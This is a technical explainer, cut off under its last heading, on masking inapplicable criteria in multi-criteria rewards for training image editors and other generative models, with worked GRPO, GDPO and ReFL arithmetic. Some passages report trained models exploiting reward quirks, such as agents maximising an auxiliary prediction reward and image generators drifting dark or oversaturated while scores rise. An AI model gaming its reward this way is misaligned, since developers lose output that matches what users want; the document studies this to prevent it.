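# Masking inapplicable criteria in multi-criteria rewards for training generative models

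## Multi-criteria rewards and criteria that do not apply

Developers usually train generative models of images, video or text in two stages. Pre-training on many examples teaches a model to produce plausible output. Post-training then steers it towards output that people want, often using a reward, which is a number that rises with the quality of the output. Because the reward has to cover many qualities, developers commonly add up scores on separate criteria, such as how closely an image matches its description and how good it looks. This works less well when one model handles many kinds of request, because a criterion that suits one request may not make sense for another. Masking means leaving such criteria out of the total.

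In *OneReward*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single image editor at ByteDance to do several tasks. In image fill, the user marks a region of a picture and describes what should appear there. In object removal, the user marks an object, and the editor has to erase it and continue the background across the gap. Gong and colleagues observe that the same well-made object can receive "completely opposite evaluations" in the two tasks. For example, if the editor paints a well-drawn vase with the right shadows in a marked region of a table top, the edit succeeds if the user asked for a vase but fails if the user wanted the table cleared.

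Scoring how well an image matches its description is also a problem for object removal. A user who wants something erased has no content to describe, so the ByteDance team gave every removal example the same generic instruction, such as "remove the specified object", only to keep the input format uniform. A score for how well the image depicts that phrase would measure nothing the user cares about, so the team gave each task its own criteria.

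### Scores, weights and masks

The generator is the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning. A criterion is one aspect on which an output is scored, such as text alignment (how well the image matches the prompt) or removal quality. A criterion is applicable when it covers something the task or prompt requires.

Scores can come from a reward model, a network that developers train to predict human judgements. For an early and influential one, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images for each prompt and broke the rankings down into 136,892 pairs. They then trained a network f to give the better image of each pair the higher number, by minimising

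−log σ( f(T, x_better) − f(T, x_worse) )

where T is the prompt, the x's are the two images, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On test pairs the network sided with the human choice 65 per cent of the time. That sounds poor until one sees that the annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate.

A judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model (which takes in images as well as text), that developers ask questions about an output. It does not need to be trained on preferences for this. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 generated images. The judge they chose to use in training agreed with a human annotator 91.9 per cent of the time.

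A rubric is the list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge works through. Some rubrics stay the same for every prompt. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies 61 yes/no questions to each image, covering matters from symmetry to the correctness of hands. Other rubrics are written for each prompt. In *RubricRL* (2025), a language model writes candidate criteria, keeps the ten most relevant, and marks the image 0 or 1 on each.

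Whatever the source of the scores, the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wₖ sₖ

R is the reward for one output, sₖ is the output's score on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight that sets how much that criterion counts. Σ means "add up over all k", from 1 to K, the number of criteria. VisionReward uses this form, with sₖ equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Its developers used logistic regression to find the weights that best reproduce which of two images people preferred.

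The masked version has one more factor:

R = Σ mₖ wₖ sₖ

Here mₖ is 1 if criterion k applies and 0 if it does not. For example, an erasure might score 0.3 on text alignment, 0.8 on visual quality and 0.9 on removal quality, each with weight 1. The plain sum is 2.0. The mask (0, 1, 1) reduces it to 1.7 by dropping the text alignment score, which came from comparing a cleared table with a stock phrase. A request to fill a region would use the mask (1, 1, 0).

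Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the same structure on a small scale in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They add three terms: a reward model's estimate of overall human preference, a judge's count of requested content that is present, and a judge's check for content that should be absent. They multiply only the last term by a gate, which is either zero or one. All three weights equal 1, which works because they first scale each criterion's scores to a common spread (decoupled normalisation).

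From here on, "mask" means only a list of K zeros and ones over the criteria, which the reward calculation uses and the generator never receives. The word has an older meaning in image editing, where it means the region of the picture to change. The ByteDance editor takes such a region as part of its input.

### How the reward changes the generator

Two families of methods turn a reward into better output, and they treat an unwanted score differently.

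Group-relative training is the more widely applicable of the two. Its standard form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. The generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's reward counts only relative to the others' rewards.

Say the editor makes four attempts at clearing the table:

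1. Sample. One attempt is clean, one leaves a slight smear, one leaves the vase's shadow, and one leaves most of the vase.
2. Score. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.25.
3. Subtract the group mean, which is 0.60. The differences are 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35.
4. Divide by the spread. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference, is 0.25. The results are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.
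5. Reinforce. The training step makes attempts with positive numbers more probable and those with negative numbers less probable, with more force the further a number lies from zero.

The numbers in step 4 are the advantages. In symbols, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

An output's advantage therefore depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, gives this as the reason GRPO often needs many samples per prompt. GRPO encourages an output with a reward of 0.65 in the group above, but would discourage it in a group averaging 0.80.

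When the four rewards are close together, the divisor in step 4 is small, so trivial differences become large advantages. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, this scaling may bias training depending on how difficult the question is, and users can switch it off. A compromise is to take the mean from the group but the standard deviation from the whole batch of prompts. Ban and colleagues do this in their three-term system, with 24 images per prompt and 48 prompts per step. Their method then converts each advantage into a weight between 0 and 1, so 1.4 becomes 0.64 and −1.4 becomes 0.36.

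Extending GRPO from text to images took some work because many current image generators use flow matching, which follows a deterministic path from random noise to a picture. Only the starting noise can vary, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added randomness at each step along the path without changing the overall distribution of images. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10 to save computation. Their generator's score rose from 63 to 95 per cent on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on GRPO for images, video, editing, speech, 3D objects and other areas.

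The other family follows the reward model's gradient. A reward model is a neural network, so its score changes smoothly with the pixels of the image, and calculus gives the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the score. The same calculation can continue backwards into the parameters of the generator that produced the pixels. Xu and Liu's team introduced this method together with ImageReward and named it reward feedback learning, or ReFL. Their generator removed noise over 40 steps. ReFL runs the early steps without tracking gradients, stops at a random point between steps 30 and 40, predicts the finished image in a single jump, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that jump alone. The team chose this range because they observed that every image scored low before step 15, and that good and bad images separated only from about step 30. Training on the last step alone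 was unstable. Later variants differ in how much of the path they differentiate. For example, DRaFT scores the final image after all its steps, according to *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026).

ReFL needs a scorer with a usable gradient, while GRPO can also use one without, such as a program that counts misspelt letters. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same distinction between direct-gradient methods and those that also accept non-differentiable rewards. Direct-gradient methods may be faster. Gong and colleagues chose a version of ReFL for their editor because, they say, GRPO-based methods often converge more slowly. They get a gradient even from a judge-like model by asking it whether the new image is better than a reference image and using the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the reward. The important difference for masking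 is that ReFL does not subtract a group mean. Each criterion's gradient goes directly into the update, whether or not the criterion applies.

### Four situations behind a zero in the mask

Papers use nearly the same notation for several things, which differ in what the zero means and when it can be known.

Some criteria are irrelevant to the whole task. Text alignment, for example, is not meaningful for any object-removal request, so the task name is enough to rule it out before the generator produces anything. In language-model training, Hugging Face gives sample code for a mixture of mathematics and coding problems, with one reward function for each. Each function returns "None" for problems of the other kind, and the trainer then leaves that function out of the calculation. The sample data label the coding problems "code", but the coding function checks for "coding", so neither function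 scores them. A masking mistake like this can go unnoticed because a function is allowed to return no score.

**Some criteria apply only to some prompts within a task.** The prompts in Ban and Hsu's system all ask for an image, but some leave more freedom than others. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for a woman walking along it or flowers at its edge, so a penalty for unrequested content would punish a legitimate artistic choice. The penalty makes sense when the prompt asks for a minimalist picture. The system therefore uses a language model to label each prompt strict, neutral or open, and counts the criterion only for strict ones. Reading the prompt is more error-prone than looking up a task name, but it can still happen before training starts, and every output for a given prompt shares one mask.

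Whether a criterion applies can depend on what the generator produced. VisionReward, for example, includes questions about hands, but a picture of a crowded market may or may not show any. Xu and colleagues note that these questions "require a mask", so that they count only when hands are visible. This mask can't be set until the image has been generated. That is a bigger problem in group-relative training, because hands may appear in only two of four images from the same prompt, and the images in the group are then scored on different sets of criteria.

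A criterion should still count when the thing it assesses is missing but the prompt required it. In the checklist that Ban and colleagues built for *Arena-T2I Hard*, questions about an object's attributes depend on a prior question about whether the object exists. If a prompt asks for a red hat and the image has no hat, the question about its colour scores zero and stays in the total. That is reasonable because leaving out the hat is the generator's error, whereas missing hands in a market scene are an error only if the prompt asked for them.

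A mask can mark criteria that apply to an example but have no score in the data. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for text on 569,000 examples pooled from several public sources. The pool covers 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, but each example has ratings for only some of them. A mask restricts the training error to the rated attributes. A response has some degree of coherence whether or not anyone rated it, so a zero in this mask means only that a rating is missing, not that the attribute is irrelevant to the request. The mask applies only while developers are fitting the reward model. Once fitted, the model predicts all 19 attributes for every response, and Wang and colleagues average the predictions into one reward. An inapplicable attribute would therefore still count towards the reward that a generator later learns from.

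## How an inapplicable criterion distorts learning

Leaving an inapplicable criterion in the reward is sometimes harmless, depending on how its score varies between outputs and how the training method combines and scales the rewards. The small calculations below show this using illustrative numbers, not experimental results. Unless stated otherwise, they use the same standard deviation as the earlier example of four attempts at clearing a table.

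### When the score cancels

Say every output for a prompt gets the same score c on the inapplicable criterion, which has weight w. Each reward is then Rᵢ = Sᵢ + wc, where Sᵢ is the output's total over the applicable criteria. The group mean also rises by wc, so group-relative training subtracts it again:

Rᵢ − mean of R = (Sᵢ + wc) − (mean of S + wc) = Sᵢ − mean of S

Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage is the same as it would be without the criterion. This holds for any c, including zero. If a judge gives every erasure 0 for text alignment, the average reward on erasures looks poor, which could mislead someone reading the training curves, but it doesn't change what the editor learns.

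The argument requires that the outputs have equal scores on the inapplicable criterion, that the reward is a sum, and that the mean and standard deviation both come from one prompt's group. If any of these conditions fails, the criterion can harm learning.

### When outputs get different scores

A criterion does the most damage when it rewards the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose the editor removes the vase from the table in two attempts and leaves it there in the other two. A judge comparing the pictures with the stock instruction "remove the specified object" might well give higher scores to the pictures that contain an object.

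| Attempt | Removal quality | Text alignment | Sum | Sum with text alignment at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table cleared | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Table cleared | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vase left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removal quality alone gives advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. If text alignment is added with equal weight, all four sums are 1, every advantage is zero, and the editor learns nothing from the prompt. If text alignment has weight 2, the advantages become −1, −1, +1, +1, and training teaches the editor to leave the vase in place.

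Intermediate weights do not soften this effect. If text alignment has weight w, the rewards are 1, 1, w, w. Each reward is |1 − w|/2 from the mean, which is also the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign. The training signal is therefore correct for any weight below 1 and wrong for any weight above 1, with the same full strength in both cases. Real groups rarely split so neatly, but the example shows why lowering a suspect weight may have no effect, or a sudden one.

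Such conflicts occur in practice. Gong and colleagues noticed a clash between fill and removal, and Ban and colleagues measured a loss when they penalised unrequested content on every prompt.

Perhaps more often, the scores on an inapplicable criterion vary slightly. Suppose the text alignment scores are 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12, unrelated to whether the vase has gone. Adding them to removal quality gives 1.10, 1.12, 0.10 and 0.12. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the advantages are 0.98, 1.02, −1.02 and −0.98, each changed by 2 per cent by the noise.

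That result holds only if the noise is small compared with the real differences. If the judge marked text alignment out of 100 and gave 20, 24, 20 and 24, the totals would be 21, 25, 20 and 24, and the advantages −0.73, 1.21, −1.21 and 0.73. One of the cleared tables would now count as a failure and one of the surviving vases as a success. *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that the variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so a criterion on a large scale can dominate the divisor. In its example, with three rewards and four outputs, one reward's variance makes up 91 per cent of the total.

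### When the real criterion ties

Noise also determines the advantages when all attempts score the same on the applicable criteria. If all four attempts leave the vase, removal quality is 0 throughout, the totals are 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12, and the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Lowering the weight does not change these advantages. At one hundredth of the weight, the differences and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller.

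*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this arithmetic on language-model agents doing tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. Success earned 10 and failure 0, and a small extra reward for predicting the next observation could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. Early in training, every attempt in a group often failed, and the extra reward then supplied most of the variation within the group. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 whether the extra reward's coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 (the software pooled up to 200 steps per group, which allows larger values than a group of four). The success rate ended at 1 per cent or less in all three runs, while the agents became very good at predicting. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level of training without the extra reward.

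Predicting one's next observation enters the sum in the same way as an inapplicable criterion, though it is not quite one. Wang adds the qualification that in every collapse, the extra signal kept varying and the agent could exploit it. Noise that the generator cannot influence should mostly slow learning, because it pushes the generator in a different direction each time. A consistent quirk of the judge is worse, because the generator can learn to satisfy it.

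Image generation is a likely example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt. Dividing by this small spread then produces what the paper calls an "illusory advantage". Under one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark, and under another the colours became oversaturated. Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This makes sense when the criterion applies, but it would probably make things worse when the criterion does not, because win rates can range from 0 to 1 however trivial the differences are.

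The noise also makes the estimated update less accurate. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when training divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the standard deviation halves and nothing else changes, this minimum quadruples.

One response is to skip prompts whose outputs all receive the same reward, as DAPO does according to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. But a prompt can pass this filter if an inapplicable criterion gives its outputs slightly different rewards, such as 0.10 and 0.12. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests either dropping prompts with low reward variance, which would exclude this one, or subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

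Leaving out the division also has a drawback. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the spread of rewards on a question indicates how sharply the gradient changes there, so dividing by it adapts the step size to each question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the benefit was largest and most consistent in the middle of training, especially on harder questions. Masking removes the irrelevant score and lets the developer keep the division.

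### Normalising each criterion separately

So far the calculation has added the scores and then scaled the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA reversed the order in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), scaling each score before adding them. They designed the method for a problem unrelated to applicability.

Ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages to quite different results. Take two outputs and two yes/no rewards, so that each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (They are not −1 and +1 because the paper divides by one less than the number of outputs when it computes the standard deviation.) Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better output now meets both requirements instead of one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO depends only on the weighted total, so any two outputs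 with equal totals get equal advantages, whatever their separate scores.

GDPO works in three steps:

1. Within each prompt's group, normalise every criterion on its own: Aₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ), where rₖᵢ is the score of output i on criterion k.
2. Add the results, with weights if desired: Aᵢ = Σ wₖ Aₖᵢ.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

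The last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add criteria. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge. In the two-output example, before this step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

Decoupling does not separate every combination of scores. Suppose three outputs score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Each score on the second reward is 1 minus the score on the first, so the normalised values are exact opposites and add up to zero, and GDPO gives every output an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues use this example but write that the advantages would be non-zero. The same cancellation occurs in the vase example, where removal quality becomes +1, +1, −1, −1 and text alignment becomes −1, −1, +1, +1, so the editor again learns nothing.

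The experiments showed real but moderate gains. Language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were trained to call external tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. The results for each method are averages of five runs.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
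| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The zero in the second row is another reason for caution about dropping the division.

The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4 per cent on AIME, a set of competition problems, after training with GDPO and 23.1 per cent after GRPO. It had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO largely preserved its accuracy on this test but did not improve it. The share of overlong responses fell to 6.5 per cent with GDPO, compared with 10.8 per cent with GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few other comparisons. With three rewards for computer code, GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors from 20.3 to 18.8 per cent on one benchmark, while the share of tests passed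 stayed almost the same.

All of these rewards, including format and length, apply to every prompt in the experiment. The results therefore support GDPO when every criterion applies, but do not show how it behaves when a criterion is inapplicable.

The arithmetic suggests it behaves badly. Take the harmless noise again, 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12, with removal quality at 1, 1, 0, 0:

| Attempt | Removal quality, normalised | Text alignment, normalised | Total |
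|---|---|---|---|
| Table cleared | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Table cleared | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Vase left | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Vase left | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The noise has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so normalizing it turns differences of 0.02 into differences of 2, as large as the difference between clearing the table and failing to clear it. As a result, training doesn't encourage one successful attempt or discourage one failed attempt. Under ordinary GRPO, the noise changed the advantages by only 2 per cent.

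The distortion grows with the number of inapplicable criteria. If n such criteria vary independently of each other and of removal quality, the correlation between the total and removal quality is about 1/√(n + 1), or 0.71 with one such criterion and 0.5 with three. With a long fixed checklist, many of whose items are irrelevant to any given prompt, the total could mostly reflect those items rather than the few that matter.

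A criterion that gives every output the same score still has no effect, since every score equals the mean. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual safeguard against dividing by zero, a small constant added to the standard deviation. Wang's experiments used 0.000001, which is far too small to matter when the spread is 0.01. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives that a group with no variation contributes zero, while a group with any variation has a mean squared advantage of exactly 1. A criterion therefore goes from no influence to full influence as soon as two outputs differ slightly.

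*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a problem that fits this account. None of the four GDPO variants it covers beat a simpler baseline. It concludes that in the plain version, which had five reward channels, normalising every channel diluted the signal for correct answers. It recommends counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The logs are weak evidence, since one run became unstable and another ran out of memory.

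Ban and colleagues use a milder form of decoupling, normalising each criterion with its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. If text alignment has a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.4, because most prompts in the batch ask for content, a deviation of 0.01 on an erasure becomes 0.025 and stays negligible. This protection disappears if the criterion is irrelevant to most of the batch. It also does not address conflicts, and the team uses a gate as well.

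### When the calculation compares prompts

Computing the standard deviation over the whole batch creates a different problem. Suppose the batch has two prompts, each with one good output with reward 1 and one bad output with reward 0. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.5. After subtracting each prompt's own mean and dividing by 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1 for both prompts.

Now suppose an inapplicable criterion adds 1 to the reward of both outputs for the first prompt. This could happen if a judge passes images by default when a question does not apply. The rewards become 2 and 1 for the first prompt and remain 1 and 0 for the second. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the added constant, so the differences from the mean are still +0.5 and −0.5. But the standard deviation over all four rewards rises to 0.71, which shrinks the advantages to +0.71 and −0.71 on both prompts,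 even though the second prompt's rewards did not change.

A constant c multiplies the advantages in this example by 1/√(1 + c²), so a constant of 3 would leave about a third of the original update. This does less harm than a conflict because the direction of learning stays correct and the effect resembles a lower learning rate. It is still hard to tune for if the mix of tasks changes from batch to batch.

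Several published methods scale by the spread of the batch, but only some are affected. Lite PPO, as Wang and colleagues describe it in their survey, has this weakness because it subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards over the batch. Ban and colleagues do the same in the last step of their calculation. One version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean before computing the batch-wide spread. This avoids the problem in the example, where the spread is then 0.5 with or without the extra point.

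Another version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean, which is 1 in the example, instead of a group mean. If we ignore its penalty for drifting from the original model, the advantages become +1.41 and 0 for the first prompt and 0 and −1.41 for the second. The bad output of the first prompt now has the same advantage as the good output of the second. With this version, even a constant score on an inapplicable criterion changes what the generator learns about individual outputs.

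The constant does not affect the last step of GDPO, because the earlier steps have removed it. However, this step scales advantages across the whole batch, so a prompt's weight still depends partly on how many other prompts have groups whose scores vary on the criterion. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that, for a single criterion, if only M of the B groups in a batch have varying scores, the scaling multiplies their advantages by √(B/M). If one group in four varies, its advantages double.

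### When training follows the gradient

ReFL follows the reward model's gradient, so an inapplicable criterion is harmless when its score stays the same however the pixels change. The score's gradient is then zero, and the criterion adds nothing to the update.

An inapplicable criterion can distort ReFL training even when it gives every image the same score. Suppose four erasures all score exactly 0.30 on text alignment. Group-relative training would cancel the shared score, but ReFL follows the score's gradient. If putting a faint object back would raise the score, ReFL pushes all four images towards an object. Subtracting a baseline would not help, because a constant has zero gradient and would leave the score's gradient unchanged.

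Let v measure how visible the vase still is, from 0 to 1, and suppose removal quality is 1 − v and text alignment is 0.5v. If both have weight 1, removal quality pushes v down with strength 1 and text alignment pushes it up with strength 0.5, so the editor learns to erase at half the strength. If text alignment had weight 3, the net push would be 0.5 toward keeping the vase. Unlike in the example with group-relative training, the damage grows gradually with the weight.

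In Gong and colleagues' system, the loss for each criterion is max(0, λ − p), where p is the reward model's probability of "Yes" and λ is a ceiling. Once p reaches λ, the loss is zero and the criterion stops affecting training, which limits the incentive to exploit the reward model. If the task gives the editor no proper way to satisfy a criterion, p may never reach λ, and the criterion would keep affecting the editor throughout training.

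The system also averages the scores for a task's criteria, so an inapplicable criterion would weaken the training signal even if its score were the same for every output. Erasure is judged only on removal quality, and adding a second, constant score would halve the training signal from removal quality. Annotators also never compared erasures on text alignment, so the reward model would have no comparisons showing how that score should vary between erasures.

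### Products, minimums and thresholds

Adding scores together lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. *RVPO* (2026) calls the result constraint neglect. A language model can fail a format requirement and make up for it by scoring well on length, even when GDPO has put both scores on the same scale. To prevent this, developers sometimes multiply the scores, take the lowest, or give one reward only if another passes a threshold.

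An inapplicable criterion does much more harm under strict rules. Suppose four erasures have removal quality of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and all get the same low score on text alignment.

| Rule | Rewards if text alignment is 0.1 | Rewards if text alignment is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Product | 0.09, 0.08, 0.03, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Minimum | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
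| Removal quality counts only if text alignment reaches 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both sums give the same advantages, as expected from the cancellation argument. The product still works when the irrelevant score is 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the shrinkage, but a score of zero makes the reward zero. The minimum fails even at 0.1, because the irrelevant score is lower than all the relevant ones, so it becomes the reward. With the threshold, the editor is never rewarded for erasing anything. If the text alignment scores varied, an attempt that left the vase in place could pass the threshold and receive a higher reward than a perfect erasure.

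Thresholds can still work well when the condition applies. Liu and colleagues wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prioritise correctness over brevity. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Every problem in that experiment had a correct answer to check against. On a request without one, such as a request for a poem, the condition would never hold, so the model would never be rewarded for brevity.

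Ban and colleagues measured the effect of applying a penalty to prompts it doesn't suit. Their reward model had started to favour photographic realism and stray text, so they added detectors for both. When a detector fires, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image. A realism detector makes sense if the user asked for a storybook illustration, but not if they asked for a photograph. The trained model beat the original in 63.5 per cent of comparisons when training included a check on whether each detector suited the prompt, and in 55.9 per cent when it did not. With another preference model, the difference almost vanished (57.1 against 57.0 per cent), although a second judge's comparisons still showed a gap. These figures come from single training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

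### Equal weights and unequal gains

Even criteria that all apply do not contribute equally just because their weights are equal. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied language-model judges that answer yes or no to each item of a rubric. The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so it reflects how confident the judge is. The paper defines a criterion's reward gain as

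Δₖ = average score when the response satisfies criterion k − average score when it does not

A judge may be more confident about whether a response contains a table than about whether it is tactful. The table criterion then has a larger gain and more influence on the reward. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts that add up exactly:

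Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria response i satisfies than the other response. G is the effect of unequal gains. E combines the residuals, the amounts by which individual scores differ from the judge's usual score for a satisfied or unsatisfied criterion. Any baseline score that a criterion gives to both responses cancels, for the same reason that a constant cancels within a group.

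Suppose three criteria have gains of 3, 1 and 1, with no residuals. Response i satisfies the last two and response j only the first. Response i should rank higher because it satisfies more criteria, but its average score is 0.67 and response j's is 1. B is +0.56 and G is −0.89, so the imbalance in gains outweighs the difference in the number of criteria satisfied. In the paper's data, the original scores ranked 99.0 per cent of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response and 86.4 per cent when it favoured the worse one.

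Rescaling the criteria so that all have the same gain, the obvious repair, made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Dividing by a small gain enlarges that criterion's residuals, so the error moves from G to E. GDPO divides by a standard deviation instead of a gain, but the risk is similar, because scaling up a criterion on which the judge barely distinguishes the outputs also scales up the judge's noise.

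An inapplicable criterion is an extreme case of this. The decomposition assumes that a response either satisfies a criterion or does not. When neither description makes sense, there is no real gain to equalise, and the criterion can add only a constant and residuals. The constant cancels, so only the residuals remain.

Fan and colleagues propose clipping instead. For each group of responses, they find a typical low score and a typical high score across all criteria, then move any score outside that range to the nearer limit. This prevents a single criterion from deciding the ranking through one extreme score. Clipping raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 77.2 per cent on the first dataset and from 14.9 to 16.1 per cent on the second. Using the clipped scores as a GRPO reward raised a model's average on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while using the original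 scores raised it to 45.8, over three runs of each.

Clipping limits the influence of an inapplicable criterion and does not amplify small noise as GDPO does. But it uses only the scores, so it cannot separate applicable criteria from inapplicable ones. In the vase example, the typical low and high scores are 0 and 1, so clipping changes nothing and all four attempts still have equal rewards.

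## Calculating the reward once criteria are masked

After deciding that a criterion does not apply, a developer must choose how to handle its missing score in the reward calculation. The developer can substitute a fixed number, leave the criterion out of the sum, or leave it out and divide its weight among the other criteria. These options all lead to the same training under standard GRPO, but under other methods the choice can make the editor learn more from some requests than from others.

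The calculations below use three criteria, each with weight 1: text alignment, visual quality and removal quality. One user asks the editor to erase a vase, so text alignment does not apply and the mask is (0, 1, 1). Another user asks it to replace the vase with a bowl of fruit, so all three criteria apply: the fruit must match the description, the picture must look good and the vase must be removed. The editor makes four attempts at each request.

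| Attempt | Text alignment | Visual quality | Removal quality | Masked sum | Masked mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Erase 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Erase 3 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Erase 4 | – | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Replace 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Replace 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| Replace 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
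| Replace 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.37 |

The masked sum is Σ mₖ wₖ sₖ, introduced earlier. The masked mean divides this sum by the total weight of the applicable criteria, Σ mₖ wₖ, which is 2 for the erasure and 3 for the replacement.

### Filling the empty place

Leaving text alignment out of the sum has the same effect as scoring it zero, and the first erasure gets a reward of 1.7 either way. Giving text alignment full marks would raise the reward to 2.7, and giving it a typical score, such as the replacements' average of 0.7, would raise it to 2.4. The developer could instead raise the two remaining weights from 1 to 1.5, so that they still total 3. The reward would then be 2.55, three times the masked mean.

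The differences are easier to see on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first three rows below, the total is divided by 3, the combined weight of all the criteria.

| Rule for text alignment | Perfect erasure | Erase 1 | Complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Fill with full marks | 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Fill with 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Leave out and rescale the other weights | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

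Only rescaling lets erasures use the whole reward scale. This matters when a developer compares rewards across requests. For example, a developer who keeps only images scoring above 0.7 for further training would discard even perfect erasures under the first rule. Rescaling is equivalent to giving the missing criterion the average score of the others. If the other scores are 0.8 and 0.9, their average is 0.85, and including it as the third score gives (0.85 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.85.

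The right fill value for a masked criterion also depends on how the developer combines the scores. For a product or a minimum, the neutral value is 1, the top of the scale, instead of zero.

### Masked sum or masked mean

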